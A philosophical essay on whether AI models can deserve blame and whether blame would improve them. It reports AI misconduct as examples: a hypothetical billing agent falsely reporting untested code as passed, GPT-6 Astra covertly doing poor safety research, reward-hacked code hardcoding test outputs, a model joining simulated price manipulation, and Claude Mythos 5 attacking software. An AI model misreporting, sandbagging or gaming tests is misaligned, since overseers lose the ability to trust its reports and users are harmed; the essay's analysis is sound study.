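Suppose a model recognised moral reasons and acted on them as reliably as Mara does. Someone who believes in basic desert would still have to ask whether the model deserves blame just for knowingly doing wrong. Our anger at wrongdoers is poor evidence of desert, so the answer must depend on what the model is like and how it came to act.

### Whether people and models act from different causes

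Duffy compares the genes, environment and chance behind human acts with the weights, context and chance behind a model's. He adds that poor training or a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) can leave a model indifferent to moral reasons, much as bad genes or surroundings can leave a person indifferent. He would adjust how far we hold such a model or person accountable.

A model's weights contain the results of all its training, so they correspond to upbringing as well as genes. The comparison is therefore inexact, but it still holds because neither Mara nor the billing agent chose their starting point.

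But parity shows only that unchosen causes exempt both Mara and the agent from blame, or exempt neither. To conclude that the agent deserves blame, someone has to show that Mara does, and that the agent has everything else that desert requires.

Libertarians about free will would reject the comparison. They think people sometimes control which of several open choices they make, and that a list of genes, environment and chance leaves out this control. Random sampling wouldn't give a model this control, because the model doesn't control the draw. On this view, people could deserve blame while models don't, but libertarians have to explain how this control differs from chance.

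### Galen Strawson's argument

In *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Galen Strawson (1994) argues that nobody can have this kind of control over what they are like. He is arguing against "true" or ultimate responsibility, the kind that could in principle make it just for someone to receive eternal torment in hell or bliss in heaven. A person can believe in this kind of responsibility without believing in hell.

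Applied to Mara, his argument runs:

1. When Mara acts for a reason, what she does depends on how she is mentally, such as how much she cares about other people's cellars.
2. So to be ultimately responsible for what she does, she must be ultimately responsible for how she is, at least in certain mental respects.
3. For that, she must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in becoming so.
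4. To make that choice, she must already have had some values or preferences to choose by.
5. To be responsible for the choice, she must have chosen those values too, using still earlier ones, and so on without end.
6. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is ultimately responsible.

People can still change. Mara might take an ethics course and become scrupulous, but whether she enrols, and how much the course helps, will depend on what her heredity and experience have already made her. The argument doesn't depend on determinism, because if a random event in her brain made her more honest, she wouldn't be responsible for that event either.

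The same applies to models. A model might write its own training examples to become more honest, but it would choose them using the values that earlier training gave it, so it would be no closer to ultimate responsibility than Mara was after her course.

Many compatibilists reject the step from being responsible for an act to being responsible for oneself. In *The Bounds of Freedom*, Galen Strawson describes the view that a normal, self-conscious adult is fully responsible for whatever she does without compulsion. He agrees that this is true in an important sense, but denies that it amounts to ultimate responsibility.

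So the dispute is about which kind of responsibility basic desert requires. It is easy to accept that nobody could deserve eternal torment for acting on a character she didn't ultimately choose, but less obvious that Mara couldn't deserve a sharp word. Anyone who thinks she could deserve one needs to explain why a milder response requires less control, since both responses are supposed to be deserved and not just useful.

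Galen Strawson traces the belief in ultimate responsibility to the experience of choosing. In his example, you are about to spend your last ten-pound note on a cake when you see someone collecting for Oxfam outside the shop, and what you do next seems entirely up to you. He thinks it would seem so even if you accepted his argument. If he is right, the feeling is poor evidence against the argument, because people would have it either way.

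### Pereboom's four cases

Derk Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, defends an argument that starts with a manipulated killer and works towards ordinary people. Professor Plum murders Ms White for selfish reasons. In every version he meets the main compatibilist conditions, which Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, lists. Plum acts from his own character, wants to have the desire he acts on, responds to reasons, and can regulate his behaviour by moral ones. The versions differ in how he comes to be selfish:

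1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts thinking about White. It makes his reasoning so selfish that he is certain to decide to kill her, which he otherwise wouldn't have done.
2. Neuroscientists create Plum and program him to reason selfishly often, though not always. His selfish reasons then make the murder inevitable.
3. No neuroscientists are involved. Plum's home and community train him rigorously into the same selfish habits, with the same result.
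4. Plum is an ordinary man in a world where determinism is true, and he kills White for selfish reasons.

Pereboom argues that Plum isn't responsible when the scientists press the button, and that no difference between one case and the next could explain why he would become responsible. Pereboom concludes that Plum isn't responsible as an ordinary man either. In every case, according to Pereboom, factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision.

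Fischer worried that people might imagine that the button gives Plum an irresistible urge. Pereboom replies by measuring egoism in invented units. The scientists calculate that 15 units are just enough to guarantee that Plum murders White, and they induce exactly 15. If Plum had just received an unexpectedly large pay rise, it would have taken 16 units, and he would have let White live. So Plum's reasoning could have led him to refrain in other circumstances, even though 15 units guarantee the murder in his actual ones. The example would also work with a more plausible reason not to kill someone than a pay rise.

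Buckareff thinks the button poses a more serious problem than Pereboom allows. He uses Christopher Peacocke's example of a neurophysiologist who detects that you intend to raise your arm and then decides to make it go up. Your arm moves as you intended, but whether it does is up to her. On Buckareff's view, Plum's decision depends on the scientists' intentions in a similar way, so it isn't an exercise of his own agency. If he's right, we couldn't reason from the button case to the others. But Buckareff discusses only the button, and someone who thinks the programmed Plum isn't responsible could start the argument with that case instead.

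### Where a trained model belongs

The closest thing to the button is changing the numbers passing through a model while it runs, which researchers can do to push its output towards a chosen attitude. If someone had done this to the billing agent just before it wrote its report, the agent would have an excuse that it lacks in its normal work.

A model normally falls between the programmed Plum and the Plum whose community trained him. A company made it for a purpose, but didn't write each of its habits into a program. The model acquired them from human writing and graded practice, and the company often discovers them only by testing. OpenAI, for instance, noticed that GPT-6 Astra did poor work on safety research but couldn't find the exact cause.

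The fact that nobody planned a model's behaviour doesn't make the model responsible for it. De Marco and Cyr's *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* describes Alfred Mele's case of the goddess Diana, who creates a fertilised egg knowing that it will grow into a man who, thirty years later, will do exactly what she wants. Nobody planned the billing agent's false report like that. But the paper also describes Natalie, a gentle woman who wakes up murderous after a freak electromagnetic storm. If Natalie isn't responsible, it can't be because somebody manipulated her.

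Randomness in a model's output doesn't make the model responsible either. In another of their cases, manipulators make the gentle Paru murderous but leave open whether she will choose to kill Peter, choose to kill his twin, or pass out. She kills Peter. If she isn't responsible, chance doesn't restore the responsibility that manipulation removed, and random sampling wouldn't restore it for a model.

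### Accepting that designed agents can be responsible

One reply to Pereboom, which philosophers call the hard-line reply, is that Plum is responsible even when the scientists press the button. Harry Frankfurt committed himself to it by holding that how freely a person acts doesn't depend on where the conditions that lead him to act came from.

Michael McKenna reverses Pereboom's argument by starting with the ordinary Plum. He points out that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that this Plum is responsible, so she should be undecided. If no relevant difference separates the cases, she should also be undecided about Plum in the button case. De Marco and Cyr explain that defenders of this reply often cite real cases, such as new parents and religious converts who report radical changes in themselves that they neither foresaw nor controlled. We don't usually excuse everything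 these people do afterwards.

On this reply, a model isn't exempt merely because a company designed it. But McKenna's reversal only leaves us undecided about whether Plum is responsible, so it can't show that a model is. A model would also have to meet every other condition for desert.

The reply is hardest to accept in Mele's case of Sweet Sally, a very kind woman. While she sleeps, psychologists replace her values with a killer's. She wakes up surprised that she wants to kill her neighbour, decides on reflection that the wish fits her values, and kills him. Calling the killing ruthless is much easier than saying that Sally deserves to suffer for it. Some philosophers compromise by saying that she is responsible to a lesser degree. McKenna has suggested that people like her are fully responsible for what they do but not for the character that led them to do it.

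Like Fischer and Ravizza's Mary, Sally had settled values before anyone changed them, so the closest parallel for a language model is retraining. Suppose a developer retrains a model that reliably warns customers about risks to keep quiet about them. If manipulation reduces what Sally deserves, retraining should also reduce what this model deserves.

### Requiring the right history

The other main reply is that Plum lacks something ordinary people have, which some philosophers say is the right kind of history. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, use this idea to argue against holding robots responsible. They note that critics usually pick a capacity that robots lack, and that engineers then promise to build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore assume, for the sake of argument, that robots have all the capacities moral agency requires, including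 consciousness and emotions, and ask how the robots acquired them.

They borrow another example from Mele. Ann is a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day, seven days a week. Her colleague Beth has decided, after years of careful reflection, that other things matter more. Their dean hires brainwashers to replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now loves the long hours too, and endorses her new values on reflection. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, though they are now alike in every relevant psychological respect.

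For robots, the argument is roughly this:

1. An agent is responsible for acting on a value only if the value is authentically its own.
2. A value isn't authentic if it is compelled. Compulsion requires that the agent's own psychology stops it from doing anything that would enable it to shed the value. (An agent that arranged its own compulsion is an exception.)
3. Engineers have to give a robot some basic goal, such as a reward function to maximise, or it would have no motive to do anything, even to learn.
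4. The robot can't shed this goal, so the goal is compelled.
5. So the robot's responsibility for actions that stem from the goal is undermined.

One objection is that people don't choose their first goals either, since babies are born wanting milk and warmth. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that what matters is how external factors determine a character, not whether they do. But they also say that the source of compulsion needn't be an agent. In that case evolution could compel too, and a baby's wants would seem to count as compelled.

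People must then differ from robots in what they can do later. Hakli and Mäkelä imagine a boy who takes on the values of his tyrannical father, a soldier, and becomes a mercenary. After a few years he grows uneasy, gives up nearly everything he believed, and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether anyone could imagine this story about a robot.

Their account of reward functions doesn't fit language models well, because normally no reward function is running once a model is in use. For a language model, the question is whether it could shed the dispositions that training left. A model with access to training software could try to retrain a copy of itself, but it would normally need someone's permission. Needing permission is an external obstacle, though, and Mele's condition concerns the agent's own psychology. To show that a model's values are compelled, researchers would have to give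 it the means and a good reason to revise one of them, and find that it couldn't bring itself to do so.

Upbringing also leaves more room for resistance than training does. When parents explain a rule, the child can accept or reject the explanation, and teenagers often reject it. Reinforcement learning works on the model's own attempts, but the scores change its weights whether or not it would endorse the criteria behind them. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) compares current systems to people who grew up under strong oppression, because others impose the systems' values and the systems can't critically revise them. But oppression usually reduces blame rather than removing it, as in the version of Mara's story where she learned her trade in a corrupt depot.

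*Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (Courtenage, 2023) excuses machines from responsibility because their designers predetermine the beliefs and desires behind their choices. This is hardly true of a language model's beliefs, if it has any. The billing agent's information about which tests it had run, for example, came from that night's work. *Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen, 2023) argues that designed systems generally lack the autonomy that responsibility requires. It allows that some kinds of design might provide this autonomy, but considers evolving artificial agents more promising. The absence of a designer isn't enough for responsibility, though, because Natalie's storm had no designer either. Evolution would have to produce agents that can revise their values, and if training could do that too, the case against trained models would be much weaker.

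### Whether the target must be able to suffer

Retributivists think wrongdoers deserve to suffer, a view that is hard to apply to something that can't suffer. In *Killer robots*, Sparrow (2007) makes this point about autonomous weapons. He argues that an agent is morally responsible only if it is an appropriate target of praise or blame, and therefore of reward or punishment. So we must at least be able to imagine punishing it. We could dock a robot's wages, lock it up, damage it or destroy it, but on the accounts of punishment he finds most plausible, none of this counts as punishment unless the robot suffers as a result.

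The suffering also has to matter to us in the way a person's does. If a victim's grieving relative asks whether the machine has suffered enough, saying that its gears have gone unoiled is not an adequate answer. Sparrow adds that if the machine turned out to be innocent, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it and owed it recompense. Nobody apologises to a model when a grader's mistake lowers its score in training, so lowering the score fails this test unless there is some further reason to think the model minds.

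A machine that met Sparrow's standard would be a full moral person. He notes that this would defeat the purpose of building robot soldiers, since we would have to care as much about their deaths as about the deaths of human soldiers.

His argument works better for punishment than for blame. If deserving blame only means deserving a negative judgement, the target needn't suffer. Even harsh treatment might require only that the target has interests someone can set back. Mara, for example, might lose a job she wanted without feeling distress. Whether a model has such interests depends partly on whether it has desires, and on whether frustrating a desire is bad for something that feels nothing. Sparrow considers punishing machines by frustrating their desires, but he still holds that punishment requires suffering.

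### Awareness without felt experience

*Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (Caruso, 2015) summarises a different link that the philosopher Neil Levy draws between consciousness and responsibility. Levy holds that people are blameworthy for an act only if they are conscious of some of the facts that make it wrong. By "conscious" he means that the person can easily bring the facts to mind, without a leading question, and that they are affecting what she thinks or does at the time. He doesn't mean that the facts feel like anything to her.

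Levy's reason is that awareness brings information together. On the global workspace theory, which he accepts, conscious information is broadcast to many systems in the brain. It can then interact with the rest of a person's beliefs and values, so that her actions express her attitudes and respond to reasons. Without awareness, people can still follow complicated routines, but inflexibly. One woman who had taken a sleeping drug got up, logged on and sent three emails inviting friends to dinner, and remembered nothing afterwards. In 1987 a Canadian, Kenneth Parks, drove 23 kilometres, strangled his father-in-law into unconsciousness and stabbed his mother-in-law to death. He said he had been sleepwalking, and the court acquitted him.

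Levy says that philosophical "zombies", imaginary beings that work exactly like people but feel nothing, would still have awareness. So a model might meet his condition without feeling anything. Researchers could pause the billing agent just before it writes its report and ask it neutrally how the testing went. If it mentions the skipped tests, and would also use that fact in deciding whether to release the software, the fact seems to be available to it in roughly Levy's sense. If the surrounding software had dropped the fact from a summary of the context, the agent would be more like the sleeping emailer. Passing this test wouldn't show that the agent deserves blame, because Levy offers only a necessary condition, and he thinks luck prevents anyone from being responsible at all.

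Even this condition is open to dispute. Timmerman and Clancy (2015) point out that it sometimes seems right to blame negligent people, who don't realise they are doing wrong. If Mara had forgotten the valve, the bookseller would probably still blame her. The Prindle Institute (2022) argues that if we can be responsible for unconscious biases, responsibility doesn't seem to require consciousness. But the people in these examples are conscious of many other things. The examples suggest that someone can be responsible for an act without being aware of what makes it wrong, but they don't suggest that something with no experience at all can be responsible.

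Gudmunsen defends the stronger claim, arguing that consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency because people competently judge who is a moral agent without knowing who is conscious. One objection is that we know other people are conscious, so he limits the argument to non-humans. Another is that a concept can have conditions that are hard to check. People could recognise gold long before they knew its atomic structure, because its colour and weight were fairly reliable signs. Conversation and moral argument may likewise have been reliable signs of consciousness while only people produced them. Now that models produce them too, we can't assume they are still reliable.

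Formosa and colleagues think a future system might be a limited moral agent without being conscious. It would have obligations to others, but nobody could wrong it, because in their view only conscious beings have interests that count morally for their own sake. Such a system could do wrong, but it could not be made to suffer, as retributivists think wrongdoers deserve.

### How uncertain the evidence on consciousness is

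Writers in 2025 and 2026 hadn't settled whether models are conscious. Keshet denied in 2026 that a model's calculations give it any point of view of its own. Formosa and colleagues said it was still debated whether artificial systems could ever be conscious.

A model's statements about its feelings are weak evidence, for the same reason as its statements about taking responsibility. How to interpret evidence from inside a model depends on which theory of consciousness is right. If someone found that information spreads widely enough through a model to satisfy the global workspace theory, a critic could reply that this shows awareness in Levy's sense but not felt experience. Better performance at mathematics or programming wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

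This uncertainty is a problem for anyone who wants to punish a model because it deserves it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 40% chance that wrongdoers can deserve to suffer. If they can, there is a 50% chance that this model has the abilities and history required. Separately, there is a 10% chance that it can suffer. The chance that punishing it would cause deserved suffering is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 2%. The chance of undeserved suffering is 8%, and the chance of no suffering is 90%. So if the punishment hurts, it is four times as likely to be undeserved as deserved. A higher chance that the model can suffer would make both outcomes more likely without changing that ratio.

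### What each view implies

The last column of the table says whether someone who changed her mind about people would have to change it about models too.

| View of desert | People | Models | Do the answers change together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert requires ultimate responsibility, which is impossible (Galen Strawson) | Never deserve blame | Never deserve blame | Yes |
| Nobody deserves blame for acts that factors beyond their control determine (Pereboom) | Don't deserve it if determinism is true | Don't deserve it on the same ground, and sampling doesn't help | Yes |
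| Desert requires libertarian control | Deserve it when they have that control | Don't deserve it merely because sampling is random | No |
| Present abilities are enough, whatever their origin | Deserve it if they have those abilities | Deserve it if they have the same abilities | Yes, where the abilities match |
| The agent's values must have the right history | Usually can deserve it, but Beth and Sally can't | Can't, according to Hakli and Mäkelä, but perhaps could if they were able to revise their values | Partly, because people don't choose their first values either |
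| The agent must be aware of what makes the act wrong (Levy's necessary condition) | Don't deserve it for what they do while sleepwalking | Can meet the condition without felt experience | Yes, for this condition |
| Deserved punishment requires a target that can suffer (Sparrow) | Can meet the condition | Can meet it only if they can suffer | No |

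## Testing whether blame would do its work when aimed at a model

A manager who reprimands Mara only to get her to test the next valve can ignore most disputes about what people deserve, but he has to care whether reprimands work. Whether they would work on a model depends on what effect we want blame to have and whether a reproach changes the model in any lasting way.

### Blame as a tool for changing conduct

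Moritz Schlick saw punishment as a kind of education that gives the offender a motive not to repeat the act and other people a motive not to copy it (Bonicalzi, *Free Will*, 2024). He thought that the wish for revenge could not justify punishment in a civilised society. He also used the educational aim to decide whom to punish. Mara's family and schooling may have helped make her careless, but Schlick looked for the person in whom the decisive causes came together. If a gunman had forced her to sign the report, society would blame the gunman because it wants to change his behaviour.

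*Instrumentalism about Moral Responsibility Revisited* (Jefferson 2019) quotes a 1961 passage in which J. J. C. Smart compares two boys who neglect their homework. Tommy is so stupid that threats and promises make no difference to him. The other boy is lazy, and a schoolmaster can get him to work by threatening him. Smart held only the lazy boy responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that blaming the boy means judging his behaviour bad and believing he would have behaved differently with a motive to do so.

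On this theory a language model qualifies almost automatically, because reinforcement learning changes what it does. But a spam filter that learns from its user's clicks seems to qualify too. The libertarian C. A. Campbell made a similar objection to Schlick, that punishment can influence animals, which we don't hold morally responsible. Bonicalzi replies that Schlick cared about where the causes of an action meet, not whether punishment would work. This doesn't seem to answer Campbell, since the causes of a dog's bite presumably meet in the dog.

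Critics also object that the theory treats people as things to manage. P. F. Strawson complained that success in regulating behaviour is "not even the right sort of basis" for blame as we understand it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* says that on such a theory people deserve criticism only in the way a faulty machine or a cracked mug does. Everyone benefits from knowing about the fault, but nobody would call the mug blameworthy. R. Jay Wallace adds that someone who blames for results has to consider everyone the reproach might influence, whereas real blame focuses on the person who did wrong.

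The complaint is less damaging when applied to a model. Managing Mara like a machine insults her, but developers manage models openly, and it is unclear whether this wrongs anyone. Part of the critics' point still applies, though. If a developer trains its billing agent to file fewer false reports, this shows that training can change the agent, which was also true of the spam filter.

### Blame as training in moral sensitivity

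Manuel Vargas agrees that effects justify blame but has a different effect in mind. In *Desert, Responsibility, and Justification* (2015), he says that, roughly, "responsibility practices help to make us better people" by developing our ability to notice moral considerations and act on them. This justification applies to the practice as a whole. The bookseller's anger may do nothing for Mara, who doesn't care what he thinks, but it can still be part of a habit that makes people more considerate over time.

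Jefferson thinks this change answers much of the complaint about management. An owner who trains a dog not to steal food doesn't expect it to understand why stealing is wrong, but someone who blames Mara hopes she will understand why what she did was wrong and then be honest about pumps and invoices too.

Vargas gives a separate account of who is responsible, under which a person must be able to recognise moral considerations and respond to them. Victoria McGeer objects that if blaming people who lack this ability made everyone else more considerate, the good effects would justify blaming them, even though they aren't responsible on Vargas's own account.

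Jefferson tries to close the gap by defining a responsible agent as one whose moral agency can be developed or sustained by being held responsible. Responsibility comes in degrees, so a child who kicks a playmate is partly responsible and gets a milder telling-off than an adult. Someone whom no reproach could affect in this way isn't responsible, though we can still call him callous. But Jefferson also counts the effects of blame on bystanders, and she admits that this threatens to reopen the gap. She replies that, in practice, blaming those who aren't responsible doesn't improve anyone else's moral agency. *Beyond the Moral Influence Theory?* offers a less hopeful assessment of the whole approach and argues that Vargas's model keeps all the defects of the older theory.

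Blaming models could do good by making either models or people more sensitive to moral considerations. On Jefferson's view, only an effect on the models would show that they are responsible.

Blame often fails to improve people, too. The usual advice for dealing with someone who takes criticism badly is to flatter and cajole them instead. Jefferson cites Hanna Pickard's work on how irrational and unhelpful blame can be, and accepts that if our present habits of blaming don't foster moral agency, we should give them up where we can. So the reason may support a frank talk with Mara but not a public humiliation. Anyone who extends it to models has to say which kind of blame they mean.

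### How a reproach could reach a model

Suppose a client writes to the billing agent, "You told me every test had passed, and you never ran half of them. I relied on that report." His words could have an effect in four ways:

| Route | What changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The same conversation | The context of that instance | Until the run ends or a summary leaves the reproach out |
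| Stored memory | The context of later instances that load the saved note | Until someone deletes or replaces the note |
| Feedback used in training | The weights, and so every later instance of the retrained model | Until further training reverses it |
| Later training text | The weights of whichever model trains on the text, often a successor | Until further training reverses it |

The client's full meaning is available to the agent only in the original conversation, which includes the client's reasons as well as his complaint. Memory software might save only "List every test that was not run," in which case later instances would receive the correction without the blame.

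Training on feedback has a much wider effect, but it usually turns the reproach into a score, and a zero for lying is the same as a zero for being slow. In an invented example, a developer scores each report 0 if the client reproaches the agent and 1 if he doesn't. On nights when tests fail, an honest report brings bad news, and 40% of clients reproach the agent for it. A false report says that all is well, and only 30% of clients find out and reproach the agent. Honest reports therefore average 0.6 and false ones 0.7. If the agent has tried each equally often, the overall average is 0.65, so training makes honest reports slightly less likely and false ones slightly more likely, even though the clients all hated being lied to.

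A supervisor who discarded the unfair complaints would reverse this result, because honest reports would then average 1. *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* (Altehenger and Menges, 2024) describes two ways that blame could change an AI system, one of which includes such a supervisor. In that one, the system detects that people are blaming it and signals a human supervisor, who decides whether the blame is appropriate before adjusting the system's priorities. In the other, the system learns what blame looks like from a large database of examples and updates itself whenever someone blames it. This needs no supervisor, so it runs a greater risk of learning from unfair blame.

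Training text is the least predictable route. A newspaper article about the false report might end up in the pretraining data of a model released two years later. By learning to predict such articles, that model might learn either that agents shouldn't file false reports or that agents tend to file them.

### Whether blame adds anything to correction

A plain correction would tell the billing agent that it had listed forty tests as passed without running them. In his message, the client also explains why this was wrong and reproaches the agent for it. The explanation could help a lot, because an agent that connects the false report with betraying someone's trust might also stop inventing delivery dates. But people can explain why something was wrong without reproaching anyone.

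To separate these effects, a developer could train copies of one model on the same set of mistakes and then count false statements on unrelated tasks. With invented results:

| What the copy trains on | False statements on new tasks |
|---|---|
| No feedback | 20% |
| Correction | 14% |
| Correction and the moral reason | 8% |
| Correction, the moral reason and reproach | 8% |

Someone who compared only the second and fourth rows would credit blame with a six-point improvement that came entirely from the explanation. If the last figure were 5%, reproach would have had an effect of its own.

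The closest real experiments vary the wording of a request or a training example. Margolin (2026), in *A Push Down the Mountain*, put Gemma 3 12B, a small model, in the position of Deutsche Bank's silver trader, in a simulation based on a real price-fixing lawsuit. A trader from another bank repeatedly asks the model to help move the price. In the neutral version, he only asks for help pushing silver down. In the "loss" version, he adds that both banks will otherwise lose money, and in the "blame" version, he also says that the model is the one he needs to prevent those losses. Each wording had ten runs, with six scored requests per run. The model traded in the direction the other trader wanted on 5% of requests under neutral wording, 25% under loss and 33% under blame. Simulated losses for clients whose orders its trades triggered rose from $0.76 million under neutral wording to $2.81 million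 under blame.

The agent was pressured to do wrong rather than blamed for having done it, and most of the increase came from mentioning the loss. Placing responsibility on the agent added about 8 percentage points, with a standard error of nearly 5, so that part could be due to chance. Trading in the requested direction also doesn't prove that the agent meant to collude.

Margolin also recorded the internal activity that texts with each wording produced, then added that activity to the model's calculations in further runs. With the states for loss or blame added, the agent refused all 60 requests. But in a test of a single saved decision, the agent sold as the other bank asked in 37 of 40 replies when emotional states were added, compared with 1 in 10 when nothing was added. So even if something like guilt occurs inside a model, it may not make the model behave better.

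If a model gives way to blame, people can manipulate it by blaming it unfairly. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) found that social framing alone can shift models' moral answers, including in harmful directions. On Vargas's view, blame serves its purpose only if it makes the model more sensitive to moral considerations, which is different from sensitivity to displeasure. An experiment on reproach should therefore include reproaches for things the model did right. If the model changes its behavior as often after those as after deserved reproaches, it has learned to appease people.

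### Permission, confession and ownership

Moral framing can also affect what a model learns, and there is evidence that permission helps. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a small model on programming answers that cheated. Each answer passed the one test shown in the problem by writing in the expected result, and would usually fail on any other input. Some copies were trained on the ordinary problems, and others on the same problems and answers with one of four instructions to write code that passes only the visible test. When all the copies were tested on new problems without these instructions, the ones that had been told to cheat in training cheated less than the ones that hadn't. With two of the four instructions, they also solved more problems correctly than the original model had, although every answer they were trained on cheated.

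Irrelevant instructions, such as one not to write in a particular programming language, worked much worse, so the meaning of the instruction mattered. In most tests, instructions that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training also did more to prevent the model from learning it. A plausible explanation is that the model learns to cheat on request instead of learning to cheat in general.

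A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) used an openly moral instruction to counter emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many other ways. Telling the model "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training almost completely prevented this spread with three sets of training data, while the model still learned the narrow behaviour.

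These results make it more plausible that a moral description could change what a model learns from its mistakes. They give no direct support to blame, because the instruction works by making the cheating count as obedience. The method is also sensitive to wording. When Wichers and colleagues tried to stop a model from learning to flatter users, telling it to "behave as if" the user's answer was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was. They tested supervised training, in which a model copies sample answers, but not reinforcement learning. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment, so a model that appears to be fixed may still misbehave when the context resembles its training.

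Developers can also train models to admit what they did. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which models trained to admit factual mistakes in simple question-answering also admitted to hidden aims in adversarial tests. In OpenAI's version, the model writes a separate confession after its main answer, and training rewards honesty in the confession regardless of how well the model did the task. If admitting to skipped tests instead lowered the billing agent's score for the night's work, training would teach it not to admit to them, just as inspectors are likely to report fewer missed valves if they are reprimanded for every report.

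*Split Personality Training* puts the honest persona in a set of additional weights, which the software switches off while the main model works. Training the persona to be honest therefore can't change how the main model behaves. The persona is more like a second inspector reporting on Mara than Mara admitting her own mistake. It may be very good at finding out what happened, but it can't build moral sensitivity in the main model. The other methods train the same weights that do the work, so training a model to be honest about its mistakes could in principle change how it later behaves.

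Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude describes the character the company wants the model to have. Claude should take ownership of its mistakes, care about their consequences and try to learn from them, without excessive anxiety or self-punishment. This is close to what forward-looking blame is meant to produce, and it does not require anyone to reproach Claude. But an instance that resolves to do better can act on that resolution only while its context lasts, unless a memory note or further training preserves it.

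Duffy would go further and tell models that they are moral agents. He wants their training data to include arguments like his and users to treat them as responsible. He leaves out reward and punishment partly because incentives work only while people control the models, whereas a model that wants to be good would need no incentive.

This contrast is clearer for people than for models. A bonus gives Mara a reason to test valves even if she doesn't care about them. A high score in training changes the model's weights, so it may change what the model is disposed to care about. The billing agent may end up caring about clients, or it may only be careful when someone is likely to check, depending largely on what its graders can see.

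Duffy expects his proposal to improve behaviour but reports no test of it. Developers could train two copies of a model on the same essays about honesty, addressed in one version to a responsible agent and in the other to a well-made tool, and compare how the copies behave. They should look for harm as well as improvement, because a model that takes its own moral judgement more seriously might act on it in secret more often. GPT-6 Astra covertly did poor work on safety research, and this was associated with ethical doubts.

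### What blame does for everyone else

Altehenger and Menges, who with Peter Schulte argued that a self-driving taxi could be ruthless, think that blaming AI systems can be worthwhile even if it never changes them. Their argument runs:

1. Blaming people has several valuable functions.
2. If blame would still serve enough of these functions when aimed at another kind of entity, we have a pro tanto reason to blame that kind of entity.
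3. Blame would still serve enough of them when aimed at AI systems.
4. So we have a pro tanto reason to blame AI systems.

They discuss systems that represent the world, have goals and act on both, and they think many AI systems fit this description. They ask only whether it makes sense to blame such systems, and leave open whether the systems are blameworthy.

They set retribution aside because they don't think the suffering of the guilty is good in itself. They also doubt that blame can hurt a machine that feels nothing and has no particular wish to avoid criticism.

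They are more hopeful about changing behaviour, because people often respond to blame by blaming someone else, which a well-programmed system would not do. They also claim that a system that has learned its lesson will act on it, because it can't suffer from weakness of will. That now looks too optimistic, since Claude Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project even though it often said, when asked separately, that doing so would be harmful. But they were too cautious in expecting systems to learn from people's reactions at some future point, since developers already train models on people's judgements of their replies.

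Blame can also start a conversation in which the wrongdoer explains herself, learns how others see her conduct and asks for forgiveness. Altehenger and Menges thought this impossible with the systems of the time, including ChatGPT, because they couldn't explain or justify their decisions. The journal accepted the article in April 2023, and this claim is now outdated. Models now reason at length before they answer, and they can defend a decision or change it when someone gives them a better argument. *Split Personality Training* cites causal evidence that connects some of their self-reports with what happens inside them. Still, a fluent justification may not be the real reason for what a model did. Altehenger and Menges also doubted whether ChatGPT could ask for forgiveness and be forgiven. Any current model can produce the request, but by the next day there may be no instance that remembers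 making it.

Altehenger and Menges's main argument about conversation doesn't depend on the model's abilities. People still discuss the crimes of American slaveholders and German Nazis, although the dead can't explain themselves or learn anything. These discussions help the living to recognise similar wrongs. Altehenger and Menges conclude that people can benefit similarly from discussing the priorities of a self-driving car that puts getting its passengers home quickly ahead of pedestrians' interests.

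The comparison shows that blame can be useful even if its target never hears it, but not that blame can do without a target who was once responsible. Suppose historians discovered that an official who signed deportation orders had been delirious all that year. We would still condemn the deportations, but we would stop blaming him and ask who had put the papers in front of him. Jefferson holds that even the guilty dead are not, strictly speaking, blameworthy now. They were responsible when they acted, and blaming them today influences living people who care how they will be remembered. Whether a language model was responsible when it acted is the question in dispute, so the example of the dead can't settle it.

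Blaming a retired model might resemble blaming the dead more closely if people's criticism of it enters the training text of its successors, which may then learn from its bad reputation. But they might learn just as much from a plain account of what the old model did wrong.

Protest, another function of blame, doesn't require the target to listen either. By protesting, a victim declares that nobody may treat her this way and asks the wrongdoer or the community to acknowledge it. Altehenger and Menges say that pedestrians can stand up for their own safety by protesting against the car's ranking of speed above human life, whether or not the car understands. Their requirement that the target have goals explains why nobody should protest in this way against a landslide, which has no priorities.

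But pedestrians could protest to the car's maker instead. If the maker chose those priorities, or sold the car without checking them, this protest also puts the wrong on record, and the maker can acknowledge it and recall the cars. Protesting to the car as well would add very little. The case is harder if the maker took every reasonable care and the car learned its priorities in a way nobody could have foreseen, because blaming the maker would then be unfair. The pedestrians could still say publicly that no car may trade their lives for a few minutes, and ask the maker and the regulator to make sure of it. That would condemn what happened and demand a remedy without holding the car responsible. So the protest function supports blaming the car only if the victims need to accuse someone in particular, and the retribution gap gave us reason not to trust that need.

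Blaming someone also shows other people what we stand for. When a colleague makes a racist joke and someone angrily objects, the victim learns that she has support and bystanders learn what the objector values. Altehenger and Menges give the example of a robot waiter that serves white customers first. A diner who objects aloud shows solidarity with the customers who have to wait, even if the robot doesn't register the objection.

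That example is persuasive, though the signal may be weaker than it is between people. Blame is evidence about the blamer partly because it is often a quick reaction that is hard to fake. A company that condemns its own billing agent in a press release has had days to write it. Scolding a robot also usually lacks the risk of confronting a colleague, which can end a friendship. And a diner can show the same solidarity by complaining to the restaurant instead.

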